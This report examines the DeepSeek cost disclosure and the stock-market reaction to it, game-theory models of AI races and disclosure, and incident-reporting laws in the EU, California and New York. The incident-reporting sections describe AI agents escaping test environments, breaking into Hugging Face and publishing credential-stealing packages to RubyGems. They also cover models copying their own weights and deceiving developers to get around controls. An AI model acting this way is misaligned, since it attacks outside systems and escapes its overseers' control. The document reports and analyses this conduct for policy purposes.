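In July 2026 another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3. Like R1, it was close to the best models, but it was not especially cheap to use, and Moonshot made no comparable claim about training costs. The S&P 500 again fell by 1.5% around the release, but Nvidia's shares fell by only 4.6%, while those of the Chinese developers Zhipu AI and MiniMax fell by 35.1% and 17.1%. Taboga concludes that investors took R1 as news about how much computing AI needs and Kimi K3 as news about competition. He treats the comparison as descriptive because other events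 affected both periods, including a renewed conflict between the United States and Iran in July 2026.

DeepSeek's claims about efficiency are therefore the best explanation for chipmakers' large losses. It is much less clear how much of the loss came from the $5.576 million figure, because R1's low price also suggested that AI would need less computing, and investors learned of both at about the same time.

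### Results of the event studies

Taboga reports raw price changes from the close on Friday 24 January to the close on Monday 27 January. Zhao and Li, in *Impact of the DeepSeek-R1 Model Launch*, estimate abnormal returns over longer periods.

| Study | Shares | Window | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taboga | Nvidia | 24–27 January | −17.0% |
| Taboga | SOX index of semiconductor companies | 24–27 January | −9.1% |
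| Taboga | Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi | 24–27 January | +2.9%, +1.4% and +0.7% |
| Zhao | US AI providers and hardware suppliers | 21–28 January | −4.6% |
| Zhao | 733 other US firms that had discussed generative AI with investors, relative to firms that had not | 21–28 January | +1.2% |
| Li | 152 Chinese AI firms, measured against an index of large companies | 20 January and the next ten trading days | +5.9% |
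| Li | The same firms, measured against an index of smaller companies | 20 January and the next ten trading days | +1.1% |

Zhao's results suggest that investors expected money to move from companies that supply AI to companies that use it. Among the companies that use AI, those short of money and those with trade secrets to protect gained more. Both would benefit from a free model they could run on their own computers. These gains may therefore have been due more to DeepSeek giving away R1 than to what it had spent on training.

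Zhao's window also contains other news. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on American AI infrastructure, in the week of R1's release. This probably supported hardware shares and, if so, the −4.6% estimate understates the harm from DeepSeek. The 733 firms also all reacted to the same news, so they amount to far fewer than 733 independent observations.

The Chinese results are weaker. Most of the gain disappears with the second index, although Li presents it as robust, and by the twentieth day the same firms are 4.2% below the level predicted from that index. Shares in smaller Chinese companies seem to have risen whether or not the companies worked on AI. Li also treats 152 firms over 11 days as 1,672 independent observations in the statistical tests, which makes the results look far more certain than they are.

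In Li's calculation with the large-company index, Chinese suppliers of computing hardware and services gained 15.1% over the ten days, compared with 4.9% for companies that apply AI. This complicates the account of the American losses, because if investors everywhere had concluded that AI needed less computing, these suppliers should have lost value too. Li's explanation is that demand for computing in China still exceeded supply. Investors may also have expected DeepSeek's success to bring more business to Chinese suppliers.

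### One training run mistaken for the whole effort

Many people mistook the cost of V3's final training run for the cost of everything DeepSeek had done to build its models. Confino (2025), in *Wall Street defiant after brutal tech selloff*, also attributed the figure to R1. The New York Sun's *China’s Bargain-Basement DeepSeek Deep Sixes Artificial Intelligence Stocks on Wall Street* called the $6 million misleading, but still compared this hypothetical rental bill for 57 days with Stargate's $500 billion plan to build data centres over four years.

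Heise concluded that the $5.6 million was probably a small part of DeepSeek's total costs. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, estimated that DeepSeek and its parent had invested more than $500 million in chips. A company can use its chips for years and for many models, so that figure is not the cost of V3 either.

Comparisons with other final training runs were fairer but still depended on the assumed price of computing. Taboga cites an estimate from Stanford University's AI Index that computing for Llama 3.1 405B cost about $170 million, 30 times DeepSeek's figure. Llama used only 11 times as many GPU hours, but the Stanford estimate works out at about $5.50 per GPU hour, compared with DeepSeek's $2. At DeepSeek's price, Llama would have cost about $62 million, or 11 times DeepSeek's figure.

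A standard format could have prevented some of this confusion. If every developer reported FLOP and GPU hours for each model separately, readers could compare V3 with Llama without making assumptions about prices, and they would be less likely to mistake V3's figure for R1's. A separate line for research and failed experiments would have shown how much the headline figure left out.

The EU's existing rules for counting compute would not have solved the main problem, because they also leave out discarded experiments. The broader count that Casper and colleagues propose would include those experiments, but not salaries or chip purchases.

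A disclosure format cannot help readers who ignore it. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* points out that DeepSeek said explicitly that its figure was not the full cost. Other people dropped this qualification as they repeated the number.

### Whether investors overreacted

Many analysts thought so at the time. Semafor argued that everyone in the industry already expected large gains in efficiency and that demand for AI was far from satisfied. Morningstar's *AI stock rout* quoted an analyst who doubted that the big cloud companies would pause their spending and who kept his estimate of Nvidia's fair value at $130 a share. The price had fallen from about $143 to about $118, so by his estimate the stock had gone from overvalued on Friday to undervalued on Monday.

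Later events favoured the optimists. Nvidia's shares rose by almost 9% on 28 January and passed their previous record in June 2025. Its quarterly revenue grew from $44 billion in the three months to April 2025 to $82 billion a year later, so customers evidently did not cut their spending on AI chips. Taboga attributes this to the Jevons paradox, in which total consumption of something rises when it becomes cheaper. Weekly use of AI models through OpenRouter, a service that offers many developers' models, grew about a hundredfold between January 2025 and July 2026.

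The sellers may still have been reasonable in January, since a serious risk often does not materialise. Suppose investors believed that Nvidia's value would halve if cheap training reduced demand for chips. A 17% fall would be justified if DeepSeek's success raised the probability of that outcome by 34 percentage points. That is a large revision, but the true comparison with Llama was also striking, as DeepSeek used one-eleventh of the GPU hours.

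Zhao argues that prices reflected an informed reassessment. The gains among companies likely to use AI did not reverse over the following month, and these companies were later more likely to discuss adopting open models and to use DeepSeek in software they published. Analysts also raised their profit forecasts for these companies, though the statistical evidence for this is weak. This evidence covers only the companies that gained, so it does not show that investors were right to take $593 billion off Nvidia's value. Nvidia's partial recovery the next day suggests that some of them changed their minds.

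### The export-control debate

American politicians drew different conclusions from DeepSeek's low costs. In a speech on 27 January, President Trump called the company a wake-up call for American industry but welcomed a cheaper way to build AI. Two days later Howard Lutnick, his nominee for commerce secretary, told senators that DeepSeek had relied on Nvidia's chips and found ways around US export controls. The leaders of the House committee on competition with China, John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, asked the administration to consider restricting the H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia could still sell in China. The administration restricted it in April 2025 and agreed to allow sales again that summer, but it is unclear how much DeepSeek influenced either decision.

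Both sides of the debate over US chip export controls could use the cost figure. Opponents could argue that the controls had failed, because a Chinese company had built an excellent model with relatively few chips. Supporters could reply that DeepSeek had trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until the United States tightened its rules in October 2023, so the stricter controls had not yet had time to work.

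To judge the export controls, officials needed to know how many advanced chips DeepSeek had and how it had obtained them. The V3 report gave only the number used for one training run, 2,048. DeepSeek could have published the same figure if it had 50,000 chips.

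## What rivals do when they learn each other's position

Rival developers and governments also read disclosures, and what they learn can change how safely they build AI. A developer may feel free to spend another three months on testing if it learns that it has a long lead, but may cut testing short if it learns that a competitor is close behind. Disclosure can therefore make AI development less safe even when everyone believes the report and interprets it correctly.

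Most research on these reactions uses game theory, the mathematics of decisions in which each party's best choice depends on what the others do. The best policy in these models ranges from complete secrecy to inspectors inside every laboratory, depending on the assumptions.

### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses five quantities to model several teams competing to build the first powerful AI.

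| Symbol | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| n | Number of teams | 2 or more |
| c | A team's capability, which chance determines | 0 to µ, all values equally likely |
| µ | Highest possible capability; the larger it is, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners | Above 0 |
| s | Safety level that a team chooses | 0 (no precautions) to 1 (no risk) |
| e | Enmity, or how much a team minds a rival's success | 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster) |

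A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e and a disaster at 0.

A less capable team can win by skipping precautions. A team with a capability of 1.2 and no precautions scores 1.2, while a team with a capability of 1.8 and full precautions scores only 0.8. But in the paper's Nash equilibrium, where no team could do better by changing only its own safety level, the most capable team always wins. The danger comes from the safety that team gives up to stay ahead.

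Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team wins 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when s × e/µ = 1/n, so

s = µ / (e × n)

up to a maximum of 1. With two teams, full enmity (e = 1) and µ = 2, both teams choose s = 1 and there is no risk.

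If each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, weak teams take more risks. Low safety harms a team only if it wins, and a weak team knows it will probably lose. With two teams, each team's equilibrium safety is s = c / (1 + e), again capped at 1. In the example, each team's safety is half its capability, and the average risk of disaster is 1/3.

If both teams know both capabilities, only the gap between them matters. The leader chooses s = gap / e, up to a maximum of 1. This is just low enough that the other team would not find it worthwhile to take even more risk to overtake. The average risk in the example rises to 5/12, or 42%.

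Particular pairs of teams show why.

| Capabilities of the two teams | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if both know both |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 and 1.6 | 10% | 80% |
| 1.8 and 0.4 | 10% | 0% |
| 0.8 and 0.1 | 60% | 30% |
| 0.4 and 0.3 | 80% | 90% |

In the first row, a leader that knows only its own capability chooses a safety level of 0.9 and scores 0.9. Once both teams know how close they are, the other team could drop all precautions and score 1.6. The leader has to match that score, so it cuts its safety to 0.2. In the second row, the other team cannot catch up whatever it does, so the leader can be completely safe.

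Knowing each other's capability thus makes close races more dangerous and uneven ones safer. In this example, close races are common enough for the harm to outweigh the benefit. When teams know only their own capability, disaster is more likely than not only if both teams are weak (capability below 1), which happens 25% of the time. When they know both capabilities, disaster is more likely than not whenever the gap between them is below 0.5, which happens 44% of the time.

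The comparison changes with enmity and with the importance of skill.

| Two teams with | No information | Own capability only | Both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 1, µ = 10 | 0% | 1% | 10% |
| e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Armstrong and colleagues write in their abstract that the danger increases as teams know more about each other. But they acknowledge later in the paper that moderately hostile teams can be safer when they know each other's position, as in the last row. The number of teams can also matter more than what they know. With five teams, e = 1 and µ = 2, the risk is 60% with no information and about 67% in the other two cases.

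### When luck can decide the race

In that model the highest score wins, however small the margin. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. Two states compete to build a dangerous military technology, and state i beats state j with probability

P = exp(m × kᵢ) / [exp(m × kᵢ) + exp(m × kⱼ)]

where k is capability minus safety, as before, and m is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a state a 52% chance of winning if m is 1, 73% if m is 10 and 99% if m is 50. The older model is the limiting case in which m is infinite.

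Public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only in decisive races. With µ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, it becomes more dangerous at a decisiveness of about 6. Below that, disclosure makes the race safer. States that do not know even their own capability are never more dangerous than states that know only their own.

The ranking changes because disclosure causes harm in close races, where the temptation to cut corners depends heavily on how much luck matters. If two states are level, one that cuts its safety by 0.1 raises its chance of winning from 50% to 73% when luck matters little (m = 10), but only to 55% when it matters more (m = 2). States that know only their own capability become careful more slowly as luck matters more, because their dangerous races tend to have a wider gap between winner and loser, where a little more luck changes the odds less.

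Even in a very decisive race, disclosure need not add much danger. With the same µ and enmity, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a risk of about 49% whether capabilities are private or public.

Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that openness is safer early in a technology's development and secrecy is safer near the end, and they use the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a bomb. It then spent heavily and tested one in 1945, even though the physicist Edward Teller had earlier feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

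A regulator would struggle to apply this advice because nobody can measure decisiveness directly. The paper suggests looking at how confident competitors are about what their efforts will achieve. By that standard, AI developers who believe that more compute reliably produces a better model are in a fairly decisive race, and they would learn what they want to know about a rival from its compute figure.

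### The missile gap

Secrecy can also start a race, because a state that cannot see its rival's strength may overestimate it. In the late 1950s many American officials believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles, a supposed lead known as the missile gap. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this belief by boasting in October 1957 that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the US Air Force privately thought that the Soviets could have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959. In 1961 the United States learned that the Soviets had four missiles to its own 40.

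Khrushchev seems to have hoped that the Americans would think themselves too far behind to compete. Instead they rushed, like the weak team that knows only its own capability. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union might have prevented the race by credibly sharing its true capabilities. But Khrushchev's boast was false, and an honest count would have revealed Soviet weakness. A state in that position is unlikely to volunteer the truth, so the example supports inspections more than voluntary disclosure.

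The truth also might not have stopped the build-up. The United States learned in 1961 that it was ahead by ten to one, yet it had over 1,000 of these missiles by 1965. Some of that growth may have come from programmes already under way. Missile counts are also a loose test of the theory, which concerns the safety of a new technology rather than the number of weapons a state builds.

The atomic bomb project followed a similar course. American officials feared that Germany would build a bomb first, and Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known Germany would fail. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, who notes that the project continued to take unnecessary risks even after Germany was clearly losing the war. In both cases, fear of a rival sped up a programme, but better news about the rival did not obviously slow it down.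 In the models, by contrast, a team that learns it is far ahead immediately becomes more careful.

### Rivals that can watch and respond

Teams in these models choose their safety level once, so they cannot make slowing down conditional on a rival doing the same. Two papers from 2026 include this option, and in their models information is more often helpful.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that develop a technology until they decide to stop for good. Each advance raises the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. When one firm stops, the other finds out only after a delay. Until then, it keeps racing and takes the first firm's customers, and a disaster remains possible. If the delay is long enough, neither firm wants to stop first, and both may race until disaster. In one of the paper's examples, this can happen when the average delay exceeds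 15 units of time.

Faster news about a rival can keep two rational firms racing if each thinks the other may be a fanatic who will never stop. In the paper's example, each firm thinks there is only a one-in-twelve chance that its rival is rational. Two rational firms could still stop on a common date if news took more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive. If the delay is between about 0.6 and 2.3, each would rather keep racing until it sees the other stop, so neither stops. Below about 0.6, it is worth stopping first because a rational rival would follow almost at once.

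In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can change speed at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed fraction g of the firms' top speed. Firms run no risk as long as they stay level with safety research. But rivals see a new model only when its developer deploys it, and a firm that secretly races until then gains a lead of (1 − g) × the time to deployment. If g is one half and deployment takes eight months, the lead equals four months' work at full speed.

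Whether a shorter delay helps depends on how dangerous the technology is. If the risk is low, firms race whatever they know about each other. If it is high, they can hold a safe pace even with long delays. At intermediate risk, they can hold a safe pace only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators, outside experts who track a developer's unreleased models, could shorten the delay. Both firms racing is an equilibrium in every case, so transparency can make restraint possible but does not guarantee it.

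The disagreement with the older models is mostly about what a rival can do with the information. When two developers learn from a single report that they are level, each sees that a small sacrifice of safety could decide the race. With a steady stream of information about a rival's pace, each developer can punish the other for speeding up, so neither gains much by trying. A compute notification that a developer files once per model is closer to the single report, because rivals can learn from it how far the developer has come but little about how fast it is moving now.

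In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) considers two countries that pause AI development, declare their compute and let inspectors count their chips. Both keep acquiring chips during the pause, and their compute doubles every six months. At the start, the country that is behind would need 12 months of secret work to reach the leader's level. After two years it would need less than six months, although neither country's AI has improved. The leader then has less time to respond to cheating, so both countries need more monitoring to deter it.

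In Gan's main example, the pause is worth keeping for 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes the pause unworkable from the start. These numbers are hypothetical, not estimates of any country's capability. But the example shows why a limit on AI development may become harder to sustain as the stock of chips grows, even if reports are perfectly accurate.

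More information could weaken agreements. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models a moratorium between two countries, suggests that a moratorium would be stable in more situations if the countries were less certain who was ahead. A country that cannot tell whether it would win has less reason to break an agreement and race. But the paper's model leaves out this uncertainty, so the suggestion is a conjecture.

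### Disclosure as reassurance

A country might disclose its position to calm a rival, but the rival cannot tell from a report on compute how the country intends to use it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) describes a state that is about to gain a decisive advantage from AI and wants to convince a rival that it will not abuse that advantage. The rival does not know whether the state is restrained or aggressive, and either kind of state could promise restraint.

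Disclosure reassures a rival only if an aggressive state would be unwilling to make the same disclosure. Suppose a restrained state and an aggressive state would each gain 5 from the rival's trust. The restrained state would lose 2 by admitting inspectors, but the aggressive one would lose 10 because they would uncover its plans. Only the restrained state would admit them, so the rival can relax when it sees inspectors arrive. If both states could instead publish a compute figure at a loss of 1, the rival would learn nothing about their intentions from the figure.

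Even a restrained state may refuse inspections. Gan cites Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the transparency needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. A list of data centres would help a rival verify a pause on AI training, but it would also show the rival which sites to bomb. Gan's own calculations include the cost of monitoring but not this danger, so they may overstate how easy agreements are to reach.

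The leading country can also offer a trade. In *The IAEA Solution*, a model by Stafford and Trager, the leader shares other technical discoveries if the country behind gives up the dangerous technology. When technological leadership is very valuable, this works only for some sizes of gap, so both countries need a reasonable idea of the gap before they can agree. But knowing that the gap is large does not always make a race safer. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite another model, by Stafford and others, in which a larger gap makes the race safer if hostility is low and more dangerous if it is high.

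### How far the assumptions hold

All of these results depend on rivals having accurate information. A rival that read a compute report would learn only the developer's approximate position, because the EU's margin of error is 30% and compute is only loosely linked to capability. The rival would have to guess whether the race was close enough to justify taking risks.

A rival also has to consider that a developer or state may lie to look stronger than it is, as Khrushchev did. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) examines how inspectors could locate AI chips and confirm that a country is not using known chips for a large training run. Inspectors would need to check the chips because, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out, testing a country's public AI products would not reveal its secret systems or how it trained its models.

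The assumption of a single winner probably exaggerates the danger in commercial AI, because several companies can sell AI at once and second place may still be very profitable. In the older model, this amounts to lower enmity (e). With two teams and µ = 2, reducing e from 1 to 0.5 lowers the risk under public information from 42% to 23%. However, when several companies deploy AI, the loser's technology can cause harm too. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that both sides then invest less in safety, because each bears only part of the consequences of its own carelessness.

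In the older models, a developer also gives up one unit of speed for every unit of safety. Some safety work, such as holding back a finished AI model for more testing, slows a developer down. But work that makes an AI model follow instructions more reliably also improves the product, so a developer has reason to do it even in a close race. The older models therefore apply best to precautions that customers don't notice.

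Finally, these models do not include fines for reducing safety. Suppose two teams with full enmity and µ = 1 do not know their capabilities. Without a fine, they choose a safety level of 0.5, which means a 50% risk. If a regulator fines each team 0.25 for every unit of safety it gives up, whether or not it wins, both choose 0.75 and the risk falls to 25%, while a fine of 0.5 per unit removes the risk.

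The regulator can impose such a fine only if it can observe safety, which compute reports do not show. If compute figures were public, rivals would learn how close the race was, but the regulator still could not tell who was taking too few precautions. Reports on testing and precautions would be more useful to the regulator and reveal less about who was ahead.

### What rivals have actually done

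The clearest observed reaction to a rival's progress comes from the space race. The United States knew that the Soviet Union had a satellite programme but underestimated it. President Eisenhower made speed a priority only after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. The first American attempt failed that December, but the United States put a satellite in orbit less than two months later.

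The reaction to Sputnik fits the prediction that rivals race when they discover that they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues contrast it with South Africa, which secretly built six nuclear weapons by 1990 without setting off a race. But they chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases are not an independent test of it. Sputnik was also a dramatic public demonstration, and a number filed with a regulator might not have had the same effect.

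AI developers have had little chance to react to rivals' required compute reports because regulators keep the reports confidential. Competitors did see the figures that DeepSeek disclosed voluntarily, and sales of AI chips kept growing afterwards. Competitors may have bought more chips because DeepSeek had nearly caught up with them, but they may equally have been meeting rising customer demand, and sales figures alone are not enough to tell which. Better evidence would be a record of a developer changing its training plans or testing schedule soon after learning how much compute a rival had used.

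Developers' public statements suggest that rivals' actions matter to them. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Fudenberg and Koh report that he answered "I think so" and that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Both men described what they would do under a condition that nobody could yet verify, and neither described a decision his company had made after learning a rival's compute.

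## Incident reporting to governments in the EU, California and New York

Compute figures give a rough idea of a developer's progress, and incident reports can show whether its precautions work. The EU and California already require developers of the most advanced models to report some incidents, and New York will require this from 1 January 2027. Officials have probably learned little from these reports so far, because the legal definitions exclude many of the incidents that alarmed people in 2026.

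### Deadlines, contents and penalties

*Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) summarises the EU and California rules for people who work at AI companies. New York's law closely resembles California's but has a shorter deadline.

| | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | AI Act, Article 55(1)(c) | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
| What developers must report | "Serious incidents" | "Critical safety incidents" | Much the same as in California |
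| Deadline | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Recipient | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour cases, the police or another suitable authority | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |
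| What the public sees | Nothing from the reports | An anonymised yearly summary | A yearly report from the office |

The AI Act requires developers to report incidents "without undue delay" but sets no exact deadlines. Those are in the Code of Practice, a set of voluntary commitments that developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code's safety chapter. Meta has not, so it has to show its compliance another way.

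EU reports should also be much more detailed than Californian ones. Signatories of the Code must describe the chain of events, the root cause and any corrective measures. They must also send an update at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. California's SB 53, as published on the legal database Counsel Stack, requires only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to.

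The fines differ even more. A company with annual revenue of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million in the EU. California's $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company subject to it, because it applies only to developers with revenue above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report incidents but do not face this fine.

No federal law required American developers to report dangerous incidents as of September 2026, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). A bill in Congress, the AI Incident Reporting Act, had not become law by late November. A federal duty could eventually replace California's, because SB 53 allows the state's Office of Emergency Services to accept compliance with a federal rule that is substantially equivalent or stricter, even if that rule does not require developers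 to send reports to California.

### Incidents that the definitions leave out

The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident fits AI models badly because lawmakers wrote it for AI systems, meaning products built for particular uses. According to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, from the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, the Act originally covered only these systems. Lawmakers added rules for the underlying models after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 but kept the old definition.

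Under that definition, an incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A model that breaks into another company's computers may cause none of these harms. The closest is harm to property, but LawAI thinks "property" probably means physical objects.

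The European Commission has tried to fill the gap with guidelines that also treat serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure" as serious incidents. One of their examples is a model that copies its own weights out of a secure environment. LawAI argues that the guidelines cover attacks by a model, although they could be read as covering only attacks on one. Its reasons are that a model that copies itself out is the attacker, and that the Code requires a report whenever a model's involvement leads to a serious breach. The argument is sensible, but neither the guidelines nor the Code binds the courts, so a developer that prefers to report less can cite the wording of the Act.

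Reporting rules are also hard to apply to unreleased models, because the AI Act mainly applies to models that a company has placed on the EU market. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, an internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release did most of the work. But some agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July, during the incident. LawAI considers Sol's involvement the more natural reason for a duty to report, and thinks the report then had to cover the internal model too. If every agent had run on the internal model, OpenAI could have argued that it had nothing to report.

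California's definition has four categories, each with a condition that excludes most cases.

| Event | When a developer must report it |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights | If it leads to death or injury |
| A developer loses control of a model | If it causes death or injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | If it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage |
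| A model deceives its developer to get around controls | If this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke deception |

Three of the four categories require physical harm or very large damage. If a foreign government stole the weights of the most advanced model in California, the developer would not have to tell the state unless somebody got hurt. The fourth category covers events that materially increase the risk of a catastrophe, even if they cause no harm. LawAI points out that a developer cannot judge with confidence whether an event has done this. A developer that does not want to report an event can usually find a reason to conclude that it does not qualify.

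SB 53 also requires developers to report only incidents that involve a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It is not publicly known whether the internal model in the Hugging Face breach was above this threshold. As algorithms improve, developers will be able to train more capable models below the threshold, and the law encourages but does not require them to report incidents involving those models.

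### The incident that OpenAI did not report

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office. It did not report a May 2026 incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry of software for the Ruby programming language, with hundreds of packages. Some of the packages tried to steal users' credentials. According to LawAI, OpenAI has not said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal that June.

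LawAI suggests the unclear definition is at least part of the reason. A company could regard the RubyGems packages as an attempted attack, and it is unclear whether the EU's duty covers attempts. OpenAI also may not have known about the incident in time. AI companies have often disclosed such events weeks or months later, and sometimes only after independent researchers found them, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. The absence of fines is a weaker explanation. The AI Office could not impose any until August, but that was also true when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

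The missing report, on RubyGems, might have been more useful than the one on the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face breach publicly on 21 July, so its report could give the AI Office details but little surprising news. A report on RubyGems in May or June would have reached officials before most people knew that OpenAI's agents could attack outside systems on their own. The office could then have asked how OpenAI isolated its tests while there was still time to prevent the larger breach. It might not have asked, though, since it could not yet enforce the rules.

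OpenAI has since promised to disclose more. In September it published a framework for reporting such events voluntarily, "even when significance is uncertain". LawAI welcomes this but warns that other developers may be less willing, and that a company can change its mind when disclosure becomes embarrassing or helps a competitor.

### Looking less hard

A developer can also report fewer incidents by not looking for them, because the deadlines start only once it knows about an incident. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers an incident, and the EU's deadlines begin when it becomes aware that its model was involved.

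Suppose two large developers in California each have ten reportable incidents in a year. The first monitors its models closely and finds eight, but reports only six and illegally conceals the other two, for which it may owe $2 million in fines. The second has poor monitoring, finds two and reports both, which is all the reporting rule requires. An official who compared their reports would probably think better of the second developer, although it knows far less about what its models are doing.

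SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary, usually every three months, of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. These summaries could reveal dangers that fall outside the definition of an incident. But the law does not say how thorough the assessments must be, so a developer can reduce what it has to report by assessing less.

In California's lawsuit against OpenAI, the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack that its agents had escaped their test environment. It also alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. If so, a reporting deadline measured from discovery would not have started until then.

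Anyone may report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, so a company under attack can file a report without waiting for the developer to notice. The office must review developers' reports, but it is not required to review reports from the public.

Employees can also report incidents. SB 53 protects those who assess or manage risk from retaliation if they have good reason to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. Kodama and Chen note that California also protects any employee who reports a violation of the law. The narrow definition of an incident weakens this second protection. If the law does not require a developer to report that a model escaped, keeping quiet about the escape is not a violation, and an employee who exposes it must meet the stricter test of danger to be protected.

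### Proposals for wider reporting

On 18 September 2026, soon after the breaches became public, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26, which gave state agencies two months to recommend changes to the state's law. According to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), he wanted developers to report "a range of loss-of-control incidents" like the recent hackings. Two years earlier he had vetoed a stricter bill that included some of the measures he was now considering, such as outside audits and a way to shut models down.

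LawAI responded by proposing amendments to SB 53. Its first priority is to define incidents by events that anyone with the records could recognise. Developers would have to report unauthorised access to unreleased weights, a model's circumvention of its developer's controls, and an autonomous cyberattack by a model, whether or not anyone was harmed. This definition would leave little room for legal dispute in a case like Hugging Face. Developers would also have to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so the second developer in the example above would be breaking the law.

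A definition based on events would produce many more reports. According to the complaint, OpenAI has told the Attorney General's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Some of these cases may be trivial, such as an agent that opened a web page it was supposed to avoid. An office that received hundreds of these reports a year from several developers would need enough technical staff to pick out the serious ones. LawAI's proposals would partly address this by giving the Office of Emergency Services power to demand records and testimony and to hire outside experts, but the office would still need money to use those powers.

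Near misses are harder to define. LawAI would require Californian developers to report them, along with any other incident that they believe matters for public safety, public health or national security. It argues that this creates no legal uncertainty, because developers know what they believe. But a regulator can rarely prove what a developer believed, so the duty would be hard to enforce against a company that played down its own problems. For the EU, LawAI wants near misses to count if they indicate a material increase in the risk from a model. Deciding that requires a judgement close to the one LawAI considers too uncertain in California's fourth category.

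LawAI also proposes attaching the reporting duty to the developer instead of the model. A frontier developer would have to report incidents involving any of its general-purpose models, including small, unreleased and partly trained ones. This would end arguments about whether a model had crossed 10²⁶ operations, though compute would still determine which companies the law covers.

California published its own recommendations on 18 November. They would cut developers' deadline for reporting a critical safety incident from 15 days to 48 hours and protect contractors and former employees who blow the whistle, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). Developers would also have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. Independent testers would check models throughout training, development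 and release, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

A shorter deadline gets information to officials while they can still limit the damage, but a developer may understand very little about an incident after 48 hours. The EU therefore accepts a brief first report and requires fuller ones later. If California shortened its deadline and left later amendments optional, officials would hear about incidents sooner but might never learn what caused them.

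Independent testers could find incidents that a developer has missed, provided they do not depend on its goodwill. Rif Saurous of the testing organisation METR told California's Senate in October that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies. One of the recommendations is that the state consider assigning auditors itself.

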